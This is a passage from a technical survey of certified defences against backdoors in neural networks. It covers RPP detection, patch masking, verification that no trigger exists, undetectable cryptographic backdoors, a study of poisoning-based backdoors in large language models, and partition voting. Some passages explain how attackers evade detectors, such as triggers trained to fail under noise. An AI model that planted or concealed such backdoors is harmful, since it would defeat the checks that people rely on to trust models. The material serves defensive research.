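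The lower limit arises because a low score requires most noisy copies of the triggered image to go to the target class, while few noisy copies of the clean image do. The two sets of copies differ only by a shift of Δ, which limits how much the model's outputs can differ between them, as in CBD's proof. A low score therefore requires a large trigger, unless noisy clean images also go to the target class, which is the sign CBD tests for.

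A detection guarantee requires that RPP flag every image whose trigger is above the limit, but this argument shows only that a flagged image must have such a trigger. The proof starts from a score of at most ζ and derives the limit on Δ, so exceeding the limit is necessary for detection but not sufficient. Suppose the 3×3 patch works on ordinary images but fails under noise. The target class's probability then drops from 0.99 to nearly zero, the score is close to 1, and RPP misses a trigger that lies between the two limits.

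The way the theorem uses q suggests the same mistake. The theorem holds for any valid upper bound on q, and a looser bound reduces the lower limit. If the defender knew only that q is at most 0.9, the lower limit in the example would fall below zero and every trigger would exceed it, so the defender could certify more triggers by knowing less about the model. This matters in practice because Lin and colleagues estimate q from only three noisy copies, so their 95% confidence bound can never be below 0.86.

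The proof implies that if the trigger is smaller than the lower limit, the expected score must be above the threshold. RPP will therefore tend to miss such a trigger, which is useful to an attacker.

The upper limit isn't sound either. Its derivation treats an upper bound on the noisy probability as the probability itself, and an attacker can choose a larger trigger. Lin and colleagues argue that the upper limit is practically infinite for a successful backdoor, because p is then close to 1 and q close to 0. But the lower limit contains the same term in q, so it also grows without bound.

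They also assume that noise lowers the target class's probability on a triggered image. This held for at least 99.6% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images in each of four attacks. The assumption is reasonable but doesn't fix the proof, which would need a limit on how far the probability falls.

Even with a correct proof, a defender could not compute the limits without the trigger, because the published certification procedure takes it as an input. For now, RPP is better treated as a heuristic detector with a theoretical limit on false alarms.

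### What RPP catches

Lin and colleagues report "certification coverage" of 84.5% to 100% on four datasets, but they present these results as true positive rates in the accompanying figure. The percentages are measured detection rates for triggers of magnitude 0.8 or more, not the share of attacks with a valid certificate.

The false positive rates in the same experiments ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, although the theoretical bound is 6%. The bound assumes that the clean calibration images resemble the clean images under test. When Lin and colleagues gave the calibration set the same class imbalance as the training data, the rates on these datasets fell to between 1.7% and 13.7%. The two sets of images still differ because the preliminary model has trained on the images under test but not on the calibration images.

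Like CBD's 5.9%, the 6% is only an average, here taken over calibration sets, though the theorem states that it holds for each set. With 100 calibration images, one set in twenty should give a rate above about 10%. In their own check, Lin and colleagues report 95th percentiles of 4.0% to 5.5%. These are lower than that calculation predicts, so the reported percentiles may be averages.

A few thousand false alarms may be acceptable when cleaning a dataset. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP had a true positive rate of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 5.9%. At those rates, if 150 of 50,000 training images carried a patch, RPP would remove about 148 of them along with about 2,900 clean images.

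RPP does better as the trigger's magnitude grows. The table shows results on handwritten digits with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Lin and colleagues ran the detector only when the attack success rate was above 50%.

| Magnitude | Attack success, balanced | RPP true / false positives | Attack success, 100:1 imbalance | RPP true / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.6% | – | 52.1% | 73.8% / 10.1% |
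| 4 | 39.2% | – | 100% | 87.5% / 10.7% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 73.1% / 4.1% | 100% | 95.2% / 10.1% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 97.2% / 8.0% | 100% | 100% / 10.9% |

Stronger backdoors explain only part of the rise in detection. In the imbalanced data, the attack already succeeds every time at magnitude 4, yet detection keeps improving at larger magnitudes.

When trigger magnitudes were below 0.8 and 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned to keep the attack working, RPP still caught 99.7% of the poisoned images if the classes were balanced, with a false positive rate of 15.9%. That share fell to 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the others.

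An attacker can also target the score by training the model so that the trigger fails under noise. Lin and colleagues added noise to 20% of the triggered images and kept their correct labels. The true positive rate was 90.0% with balanced classes and 59.7% at the strongest imbalance. They didn't test larger shares, which might weaken detection further.

The next table compares RPP with three other methods on CIFAR-10, using published rates averaged over ten kinds of attack. IBD-PSC checks whether the network's answer stays the same when its parameters are scaled, and TED tracks how an image's features change from layer to layer.

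| Method | Balanced: true / false positives | 200:1 imbalance: true / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| RPP | 95% / 9% | 59% / 13% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% / 10% | 43% / 24% |
| TED | 91% / 10% | 37% / 20% |
| STRIP | 57% / 17% | 10% / 19% |

RPP's advantage is small when the classes are balanced and grows with the imbalance. Lin and colleagues used the competing methods' recommended settings without tuning them for imbalanced data, which probably increased RPP's advantage.

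### Limiting false alarms on incoming images

A defender can cap the false positive rate of almost any input check. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for a running model. Its method is called CBD but is unrelated to the certified detector of backdoored models with the same name.

The defender chooses a score that should be high for triggered images, computes it for n clean images, and raises an alarm when a new image scores above a threshold. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the defender places the threshold so that this share of the clean scores is at or below it:

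1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The false positive rate then stays within α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of clean images. The square-root term is a safety margin against an unrepresentative sample. With 1,000 clean images and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. For α = 5%, this puts the threshold near the 99.3rd percentile, so typically about 0.7% of clean images would set off an alarm.

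The margin also determines how many clean images the defender needs. With 100 images, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so the theorem cannot support a limit below 13.6%. A limit of 1% requires more than 18,400 images. The theorem also requires new clean images to come from the same source as the old ones. If a camera starts taking pictures at night, its images could exceed the limit without any attack.

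The theorem doesn't guarantee that the check catches any triggers. A random score for each image would also satisfy the theorem, but would flag triggered images no more often than clean ones. Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a detection rate without assumptions about the triggered images. They derive the best possible test for a simple case where the data follow a normal distribution, the classifier is linear and the defender knows the trigger's magnitude. In that case, the defender can recover the trigger exactly from the backdoored classifier, but this is not true of ordinary networks.

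For real networks, the score measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average of the clean images, giving more weight to deviations in directions where clean features vary little. The defender therefore needs access to these features. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.0. It was 1.0 for a patch, 0.96 for a blended pattern and 0.93 for a warp, while STRIP's AUC on the same three attacks was 1.0, 0.61 and 0.39. On traffic signs, the score did worse against stripes (0.76) and against TaCT (0.71), an attack designed to make triggered and clean features hard to separate. These results are heuristic, and the trigger's area doesn't explain the differences between them.

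### Covering the image piece by piece

Masking gives a detection guarantee for patches. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) slides a grey square over the image, classifies each covered copy and checks whether the predictions disagree. If the square is larger than the patch, some copies hide the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence the network's predictions on those copies.

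The simplest rule, as *MRCert* (2026) defines it, is to raise an alarm if any covered copy gets a different label from the uncovered image. The masks must together cover every possible patch position, so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

1. Take a clean image whose covered copies all receive the correct label.
2. The attacker adds a patch. At least one mask hides all of it.
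3. Under that mask, the patched image and the clean image are identical, so the network gives the correct label.
4. If the network mislabels the uncovered patched image, the two answers differ and the defender gets an alarm.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, prove a version of this result that makes no assumption about how the network was trained. They write about adversarial patches, not backdoors. The extension to backdoors is a derivation from the four steps, which hold for a backdoored network under these conditions:

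- The trigger changes pixels only inside one region that some mask can hide.
- The mask replaces those pixels with fixed values, so no trace of the trigger remains.
- The network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same pixels.
- The network correctly classifies every covered copy of the clean image.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the trigger's pattern or how strongly it changes the pixels. The defender can test the last condition on clean, labelled images without knowing the trigger. If an attacker tried to defeat the method by making the grey square itself the trigger, the network would mislabel clean images covered by the square, and the defender would see that few or no images qualify.

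The guarantee doesn't cover blended patterns, warps or two distant patches, because no single mask hides them. It also doesn't hold for a backdoor that reacts to the computing environment, because it requires the model to give identical outputs for identical pixels. The defender can't tell whether the guarantee covers an incoming image without having its clean version. The defender can measure the share of clean test images that qualify, but an attacker who knows the model can choose images that don't.

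### The cost of larger masks

Suppose the defender wants to detect patches up to 8×8 pixels on a 32×32 image and moves the mask four pixels at a time. A patch may start up to three pixels after the nearest mask position, so the mask must be 8 + 3 = 11 pixels wide. Seven positions in each direction cover the image, so the defender runs the model on 49 masked copies and the original image. Each mask hides 121 of the 1,024 pixels, or 12%. The table gives the same calculation for other patch sizes and step lengths.

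| Largest patch | Step | Mask | Covered copies | Share of image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 | 6×6 | 64 | 4% |
| 8×8 | 1 | 8×8 | 625 | 6% |
| 8×8 | 4 | 11×11 | 49 | 12% |
| 8×8 | 8 | 15×15 | 16 | 22% |
| 16×16 | 4 | 19×19 | 25 | 35% |
| 22×22 | 4 | 25×25 | 9 | 61% |

The masks limit patch size because they hide too much of the picture. With 35% of it covered, a network may no longer recognise a small object, and one wrong prediction is enough to remove the guarantee for that image. Computing time isn't the limit, since larger patches need fewer predictions at a fixed step.

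McCoyd and colleagues tolerate scattered errors by using more masks. For 5×5 patches on 28×28 images, they move a 7×7 mask one pixel at a time, which takes 484 predictions. Wherever the patch is, nine neighbouring mask positions each cover it completely. The defence raises an alarm only if all nine predictions in one 3×3 block of neighbouring positions agree on one label and all nine in another block agree on a different label.

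An alarm doesn't reveal the correct label, as *CrossCert* (2024) notes. *PatchCleanser* (2021) recovers the label with a second round of masks. Its guarantee is harder to obtain because the network must classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Checking this takes 1,225 predictions for 49 masks. A defender who controls training can make the guarantee easier to obtain by training on masked images, as *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) does. The guarantee remains valid because the test doesn't change.

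### How many images qualify

Zhou and colleagues also propose HiCert, which extends the guarantee to some images whose covered copies include wrong answers. HiCert also raises an alarm when any covered copy is labeled with confidence below a threshold. The guarantee applies to a clean image if every wrong answer among its covered copies falls below that threshold. The copy whose mask hides the patch then gets either a different label or a low-confidence one. This reasoning again relies on the covered images being identical with and without the patch, so it extends to backdoors in the same way.

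The table gives certified accuracy, the share of clean images that the network classifies correctly and that the guarantee covers. The smaller patches cover 0.5% of the image. The larger ones cover 2%, or 2.4% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. HiCert's confidence threshold is 0.8.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Simple rule, smaller / larger patch | HiCert, smaller / larger patch |
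|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.5% | 71.7% / 69.3% | 82.1% / 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 78.8% / 75.0% | 89.4% / 88.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.5% | 82.2% / 74.3% | 93.0% / 91.7% |

On a 32×32 image, these areas correspond to patches of roughly 2×2 and 5×5, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for 8×8 or 16×16 patches. For traffic signs, Zhou and colleagues report that the simple rule's certified accuracy drops considerably as patches grow towards 18% of the image. With the smaller patch, the simple rule certified 82.2% of traffic signs on one network and 42.8% on another with similar ordinary accuracy. None of these networks had a planted backdoor, so a defender would have to measure the rate on the model in question.

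HiCert's higher rates come with many more false alarms. On ImageNet with the larger patch, the simple rule raised an alarm on 16.0% of the clean images the network classified correctly, and HiCert on 48.6%. Lowering HiCert's confidence threshold to 0.5 reduced its false alarms to 25.6% and its certified accuracy to 77.9%. *PatchGuard++* (2021) instead ignores disagreements in which the covered copy's label has low confidence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this rule cut false alarms to 5.6% at a threshold of 0.5, but certified only 61.4% of the images.

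The simple rule is vulnerable on images without a certificate. Zhou and colleagues attacked it with adversarial patches covering 2% of the image and evaded it on almost all the uncertified images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and on more than a quarter of those from the traffic-sign dataset.

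## Proving that no trigger of a given size exists

The masking guarantee covers one image at a time. Pham and Sun aim to show that, for a given target class, no patch of a chosen shape, placed anywhere in the image, reaches a chosen success rate. Their method needs the trained network and some clean, labelled images, and does not depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. It gives statistical evidence that no such patch exists, finds one, or ends without an answer.

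### Checking every pattern at once

A 3×3 patch on a grey-scale image has nine pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns for each position. Nobody can test them one by one. Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values instead of single values, so one calculation covers all the patterns. For one image, one target class and one patch position, it has three steps:

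1. Let each of the nine patch pixels take any value from 0 to 1, and keep the rest of the image as it is.
2. Go through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, calculate a lower and an upper limit that hold for every possible pattern.
3. Compare the class scores. If the target class's upper limit is no higher than another class's lower limit, no pattern at this position can send this image to the target class.

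The range between the limits includes every value the neuron can produce, so the method cannot prove a false claim. The range may also include values the neuron cannot produce, so the method can fail to prove a claim that is true.

Suppose only one pixel x can vary, from 0 to 1, and the target class scores x while another class scores x + 0.5. The second score is always higher, but the scores range from 0 to 1 and from 0.5 to 1.5, and comparing these overlapping ranges can't prove it. Pham and Sun therefore use DeepPoly, a form of abstract interpretation that also bounds each neuron by linear formulas in the neurons of the previous layer. A solver can derive from these formulas that the difference is always 0.5. The formulas are exact for weighted sums but approximate for activation functions, the non-linear steps between them, and the approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

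A backdoor uses the same patch on every image, so the method examines images in sets of, say, five. It can rule out a position as soon as it finds an image in the set on which no pattern there works. If it finds no such image, it combines the formulas for all five images, with the same nine unknown pixel values, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them all. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the method rules out the position. Otherwise an optimiser searches for a real patch that works on all five images, because the solver's solution may depend on values that the network cannot produce. The set is safe if the method rules out every position.

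### From five images to a success rate

A safe set shows only that no patch works on all five of its images. To extend this to a 90% success rate, suppose some patch works on 90% of images. It then works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at most 41% of random sets can be safe. If clearly more than 41% are safe, no such patch exists.

Pham and Sun draw one random set after another and stop when the evidence is strong enough. They use a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible shares of safe sets, here 42% and 40%. After n rounds with z safe sets, they calculate

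(0.400 / 0.420)ᶻ × (0.600 / 0.580)ⁿ⁻ᶻ

and accept that there is no such patch once this ratio falls to about 0.0101. Each safe set multiplies the ratio by 0.952, and any other result multiplies it by 1.034. A set on which the method reaches no answer therefore counts against the claim.

The example network had three hidden layers of ten neurons. With the digit 0 as the target class, the test ended after 95 rounds, the smallest number the formula allows, so all 95 sets must have been safe. The digits 8, 3, 5 and 2 took 98, 100, 117 and 188 rounds. The formula implies that 2, 3, 13 and 55 of these rounds, respectively, did not produce a safe set. Even for the digit 2, 71% of the sets were safe.

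Ninety-five safe rounds are much stronger evidence than the 1% error limit requires. If a patch with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of six safe sets in a row would already be below 0.5%. The test needs so many rounds because it must distinguish two shares only two percentage points apart. A defender who expects nearly all sets to be safe could plan a much shorter test.

The error limit applies to each target class separately, so with ten classes the chance of at least one wrong conclusion could be as high as 10%. Strictly, the limit also covers only patches that work on at least 90.3% of images, because a rate of exactly 90% falls between the two values the test compares.

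The number of images in each set also matters. If a set has only one image, some patch can often fool even a clean network on that image, so few sets are safe. With thousands of images, each round takes too long. Pham and Sun chose sets of five and ten images by experiment.

### Results for 3×3 patches

Pham and Sun first tested the part of the method that examines a single set of images. They used 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits. The set was the first 100 test images, excluding those that a network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. With ten target classes per network, there were 510 tasks, and they verified 455 of them (89%).

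A successful verification rules out only patches that work on every image in the set. A backdoor with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of 100 random images 63% of the time, and verification could then succeed even though the backdoor exists.

Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and their average times ranged from 14 seconds to just under six hours. The six larger networks, three of them convolutional, took 6 to 237 minutes, and Pham and Sun verified all of them. Tanh networks took about ten times as long as ReLU or sigmoid networks, probably because DeepPoly's bounds are looser for tanh.

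The full statistical method is much slower because it repeats this work on many sets. Pham and Sun ran it on six of the small networks. They limited each target class to two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for networks with five. The table shows average times in minutes for four of the networks. Its first row shows the smallest possible number of rounds, calculated from the test's formula.

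| | 90% success, sets of 5 | 90%, sets of 10 | 80%, sets of 5 | 80%, sets of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest rounds | 95 | 150 | 155 | 206 |
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 32 | 47 | 56 | 69 |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 342 | 494 | 552 | 600 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 477 | 588 | 600 | 600 |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

An average of 600 minutes means the method ran out of time for all ten target classes. In the fastest setting, it verified every class on three of the six networks and nine classes on a fourth. Ruling out weaker backdoors takes longer. This is because a patch that works on only 80% of images often fails on at least one image in a set of five, so a safe set is weaker evidence against it.

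The method can also find triggers. In the 33 networks with a working backdoor, the optimiser recovered exactly the white square that Pham and Sun had planted, in 50 seconds on average. This test was easier than a real search because they used only images on which the planted square was known to work, which a defender cannot do.

The method found two patches in one clean network, which had only three hidden layers of ten neurons. One patch made the network classify at least 80% of the test images as the digit 2, and the other did the same for the digit 5.

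### Existing solvers and smaller copies of the model

Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022), in *VPN*, use existing verification programs instead of a purpose-built one. Programs such as Marabou and nnenum can search for an input that makes a network give a certain answer, or prove that there is none. The user chooses a patch size and the number k of test images on which a trigger may fail. VPN then takes these steps:

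1. For one image, one patch position and one target class, have the solver look for pixel values that send the image to that class.
2. Try the resulting patch on the other test images. If it fails on no more than k of them, report it as a trigger.
3. If it fails on more, exclude that exact combination of pixel values and return to the solver.
4. After the search has failed for k + 1 images at every position and for every class, declare the model free of poisoning.

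The last step uses the fact that any trigger failing on at most k images must work on at least one image in every set of k + 1. If the solver has proved that no patch of the given size works on any image in one such set, then no such trigger of that size exists.

However, the published pseudocode treats a solver timeout as proof that no pixel values work. Enough timeouts would therefore lead VPN to declare a model free of poisoning without proof. Timeouts are likely because each pass through step 3 excludes only one of an enormous number of combinations. A correct version would need a separate "unknown" result, as in Pham and Sun's method.

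The experiments did not test this part of VPN. Sun and colleagues used 16 digit images and set k to 15, so the program stopped at the first 3×3 patch that worked on a single image. They then measured how well each of the four patches worked on other images. Three patches came from the smallest network and one from the next smallest. The table shows the results on all four poisoned networks, each with the digit 7 as its target class.

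| Network | Planted trigger | Patches found by VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 10 layers of 10 neurons | 99.9% | 95.7–97.3% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers of 20 neurons | 99.1% | 85.8–94.7% |
| Convolutional, 75,242 parameters | 99.0% | 57.9–74.5% |
| Convolutional, 746,138 parameters | 98.9% | 39.9–81.1% |

All these rates are far above the 10% or so expected without a trigger. The patches therefore transferred to larger networks, although they differed from the planted white square in pattern and sometimes in position. For models too large for the solver, Sun and colleagues propose that the defender train a small model on the same data, find a trigger in it, and try that trigger on the large model.

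In the traffic-sign experiment, the planted trigger was a Firefox logo with a 100% success rate. After 5,108 seconds (85 minutes), the solver returned a patch that sent just over 30% of signs to the target class on the network it had analysed. The same patch sent 60% of signs to that class on a network with more than three times as many parameters. Both rates are suspiciously high for one class out of 43, but much lower than the planted trigger's.

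A success rate in this range doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. Sun and colleagues also ran VPN on clean digit networks and found a patch with success rates of 57.3% and 68.2% on the two fully connected ones, higher than some of the rates on the poisoned convolutional networks. They did not test a clean traffic-sign network. The patch from the clean networks did not transfer to clean convolutional networks, whereas the patches from poisoned networks did. Transfer between kinds of network may therefore be a better sign of poisoning than the success rate alone, but a handful of patches is too few to establish this.

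Training a small model requires the original training data, or at least data with the same poison. If the attacker edited the large model's weights by hand, the small one would not contain the backdoor. For the same reason, a proof about the small model is not a proof about the large one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proving a property of a network through a simplified version requires proving both that the property holds for the simplified network and that the simplified network's possible outputs include all those of the original. A separately trained model has no such relation to the original. Sun and colleagues mention simplified networks of this kind as a possible extension.

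### Larger patches

Pham and Sun's results cover only 3×3 patches. A larger patch has fewer possible positions but many more free pixels, as the table shows for a 28×28 digit image.

| Patch | Free pixels | Positions | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 676 | 1.1% |
| 5×5 | 25 | 576 | 3.2% |
| 10×10 | 100 | 361 | 12.8% |
| 20×20 | 400 | 81 | 51% |
| 28×28 | 784 | 1 | 100% |

Enlarging the trigger from 3×3 to 10×10 nearly halves the number of positions to check, which saves some time. But each first-layer neuron in a fully connected network sums weighted pixel values, so with weights of similar size, eleven times as many free pixels make its range of possible values about eleven times as wide. The ranges in later layers widen too, until the possible scores of all the classes overlap and the method can no longer rule anything out.

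Better solvers cannot remove this limit entirely, because the claim that no trigger exists is false for a large enough patch. A 28×28 patch replaces the whole image, so a picture of a 7 is a "trigger" for the digit 7 in any accurate network. A 20×20 patch can cover most handwritten digits in this dataset and replace them with another digit. Even for a good clean network, the claim becomes false somewhere between 3×3 and 20×20, and the small clean networks show that it can be false at 3×3 for a poor network.

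Research on universal perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many different images, supports this argument. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen trained models to resist such changes in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018). The changes that still fooled these models were clearly visible and contained patterns from the scene the attacker wanted the model to see. A large patch has room for such patterns, and a model that responds to them may be recognising what the patch shows.

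Some small changes to an image should change the model's answer. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a horizontal line across the top of a 1, which can turn it into a 7, so a model that ignored the line would be wrong. A user should not expect every image to keep its label under a patch that can draw such a line. Pham and Sun's condition is more reasonable because it requires one patch at one position to work on most images, and a line that turns a 1 into a 7 does not turn an 8 into a 7.

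If the attacker's patch is not square, Pham and Sun suggest verifying a square large enough to cover it, which they describe as sound but more often inconclusive. The method is sound if, for each position, at least one image in the set resists every possible filling of the square, because those fillings include the smaller trigger surrounded by the image's own pixels. But a proof that combines several images is not always sound, because the solver then requires the whole square to be the same on all of them. A real 3×3 trigger inside a 5×5 square leaves 16 pixels that differ between images, so the proof doesn't cover it. This matters only for triggers that depend on the pixels around them.

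The method can cover a few other kinds of trigger. If a backdoor affects only one class, the defender uses only images from that class. If a pattern is blended in at a known rate, the formula for the affected pixels changes but stays linear. But a blended pattern usually covers the whole image, so the limits may again become too loose. Reflections are even harder, because the defender would have to describe where each one appears.

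### Faint triggers across the whole image

A newer verifier covers additive triggers that change every pixel slightly. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) limits the change at each pixel value to a small number ε. It then calculates the share of images that a model is guaranteed to classify correctly, whichever single change within that limit is added to them all. If that share is 80%, no additive trigger within the limit can cause errors on more than 20% of those images. A white square exceeds any small limit because it can change a dark pixel by the full range from 0 to 1.

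Ordinary robustness verifiers give a much lower figure because they let the attacker choose a different change for each image. If brightening a certain pixel makes a model misclassify one image, and darkening it makes the model misclassify another, an ordinary verifier certifies neither image. But a trigger that must be the same for both images can't both brighten and darken the pixel, so it fools only one of them.

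To account for this, Zeng and colleagues derive lower limits on the correct class's lead over each other class, written as linear functions of the shared change. An optimiser then finds the change that leaves the fewest images certified. This is a mixed integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of whole-number variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network, so the method is feasible for networks too large for an exact solver.

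A proven formula also extends the result to new images from the same source. At 95% confidence, it subtracts about 13 percentage points from the certified share for a sample of 100 random images, and about 4 for a sample of 1,000. A certified share of 80% on 1,000 images would therefore guarantee about 76% on new images, at the same confidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks that included ResNets. They report that it also identifies the target classes of backdoored models. That use is heuristic, since a low certified share may come from loose limits rather than a backdoor.

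Loose limits are a serious problem for models that were not trained with verification in mind. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) could certify 35.62% of images against universal perturbations when they used their own training method, but only 1.51% when they used existing methods for resisting such perturbations. A downloaded model may therefore be impossible to certify even if it has no backdoor.

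According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers now routinely certify moderately large convolutional networks and ResNets, but still have difficulty with transformers and with properties that relate several runs of a network. The absence of a trigger is such a property because it concerns the same trigger on many images, so progress in ordinary robustness verification does not carry over directly.

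### Why checking for triggers is harder than checking robustness

Wurm (September 2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is harder in the worst case than certifying robustness, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The theorem concerns networks with ReLU activations and a patch at a fixed place in the image, each of whose pixels takes one of a finite list of values. A trigger here is a patch pattern that sends every allowed image to the target class.

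A robustness check tests whether any image within a certain range changes a model's answer. If one does, anybody can confirm this quickly by running the model on that image. Someone who has found a trigger pattern must still show that it works on every image, which is itself a robustness problem. Looking for a trigger therefore involves two hard searches, one for a pattern and, within it, one for an image on which that pattern fails.

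Computer scientists call the class of problems with this structure Σ₂ᴾ. Wurm shows that trigger detection is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it is in this class and at least as hard as any other problem in it. Even using a perfect robustness verifier a number of times that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the network would not be enough to decide every case, unless several complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. A complete method therefore cannot replace the search through patterns with a modest number of robustness checks.

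The theorem is about the hardest cases, so a method could still work on many ordinary networks. It also requires the trigger to work on every allowed image, including random noise if the rules allow it. Pham and Sun make the problem easier by considering small sets of real images. With five given images, a proposed patch can be tested by running the network five times, so the second hard search is unnecessary. However, their conclusion about other images is statistical rather than certain.

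It is still unknown whether the problem is equally hard when pixels can take any real value. Wurm shows that his proof fails in that case, because intermediate pixel values let the attacker satisfy the formal condition in ways that the finite list rules out. He suggests that this might explain why trigger inversion, which also searches over continuous values, sometimes reconstructs patterns that nobody planted. His example is an artificial network, so this explanation is only a conjecture. A defender can test it in a given case by rounding the reconstructed trigger to the 256 available brightness levels and checking whether it still works. Continuous values do not cause this problem for proofs of absence, because a proof that covers all values from 0 to 1 also covers the 256 that an image file can store.

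### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A different kind of limit comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

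Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about undetectable backdoors. In the first, the defender can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An attacker can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. In the second, the defender has the complete model and its training data but still can't do better than guess whether the model has a backdoor. The second result is much stronger, but they prove it only for particular learning methods based on random features, including a simple type of network with one hidden layer, and not for the deep networks in common use.

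This rules out an efficient detector that works for all models and all backdoors. It also limits proofs that a model has no trigger. Suppose an undetectable backdoor exists for some learning method. An efficient verifier cannot prove that the backdoored models resist all small changes, because they don't. If it could prove this for the clean models, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which no efficient method can do. So the verifier must also fail on nearly all clean models from this method.

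The result does not rule out a proof about fixed patches, because the attacker in this setting calculates a new change for each input, whereas Pham and Sun consider the same patch on every image. Their method could correctly prove that a model has no 3×3 trigger with a 90% success rate even if the model contains a cryptographic backdoor.

Neither Wurm's theorem nor the cryptographic result implies the other. Wurm's theorem means that any complete method must be slow on some networks, even if nobody has tried to hide anything. It leaves open whether a slow method could succeed, and whether most backdoors are easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can produce models on which every efficient test fails, but their result depends on cryptographic assumptions and, when the defender can inspect the whole model, on the learning method.

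An attacker who can only poison training labels has less power to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that respond to any input satisfying a secret rule. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by poisoning labels only if ordinary training can teach a model the rule from labelled examples. In that case, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

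Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easily learned secret rule, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, neither did better than chance. This is consistent with the cryptographic result, in which the attacker controls more than the labels. The defender also needs representative inputs labelled as activating the backdoor, which a user who has only the model lacks.

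## Training a model that small triggers provably cannot change

A defender who controls training can stop a backdoor from working without finding it. The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. The model will give a test image the same label whatever an attacker does, within stated limits, to that image and the training data. The method does not detect the poisoned images, which stay in the training set, so the defender may never learn of the attack. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) presents such guarantees as a way to end a cycle in which new attacks bypassed almost every defence supported only by experimental results.

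Unlike with CBD, the defender can check the condition for this guarantee, because it depends only on how clearly many trained models agree. The check works even if the data are already poisoned. The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the training data by no more than set limits. If the attacker stayed within those limits, this includes the clean data, so a certified answer is the one that clean data would have given. The defender still has to choose the limits, and a guarantee against 50 poisoned images does not cover an attacker who supplied 500.

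A stable answer can also be wrong, so researchers again report certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers.

### Counting votes

The simplest method divides the training images into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. Levine and Feizi proposed it in 2021 as Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). An image's content alone determines which part it goes to, so adding one poisoned image affects only one model.

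Suppose eleven models vote on a photograph of a stop sign, and eight answer "stop" while three answer "speed limit". An attacker who corrupts one model can at most turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote. Corrupting two models still leaves "stop" ahead six to five, but corrupting a third can reverse the result. The answer is therefore safe against two added training images but only one altered image, because altering an image can remove it from one model's training data and add the new version to another's.

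This argument holds for triggers of any size. If the photograph has a large yellow sticker on it, the vote guarantees that the poisoned models give the same answer that models trained on clean data would have given to that photograph with the sticker on it. Models trained without the sticker will probably ignore it, but the vote does not guarantee this. A sticker that hides most of the sign could mislead clean models too.

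To guarantee the answer the sign would get without the sticker, the defender also has to limit what a trigger can do to the models that the attacker did not corrupt. PECAN, a 2023 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, combines the vote with a robustness proof for each model. Suppose the defender can prove that no trigger of a given size changes seven of the eight "stop" votes. In the worst case, the trigger flips the eighth and the vote is seven to four. One corrupted model makes it six to five, and a second reverses it, so the answer is safe against any trigger of that size combined with one poisoned image added to the training data. The defender can prove fewer votes against a larger trigger. With six proven votes, the guarantee holds only if no images are poisoned, and with five there is no guarantee.

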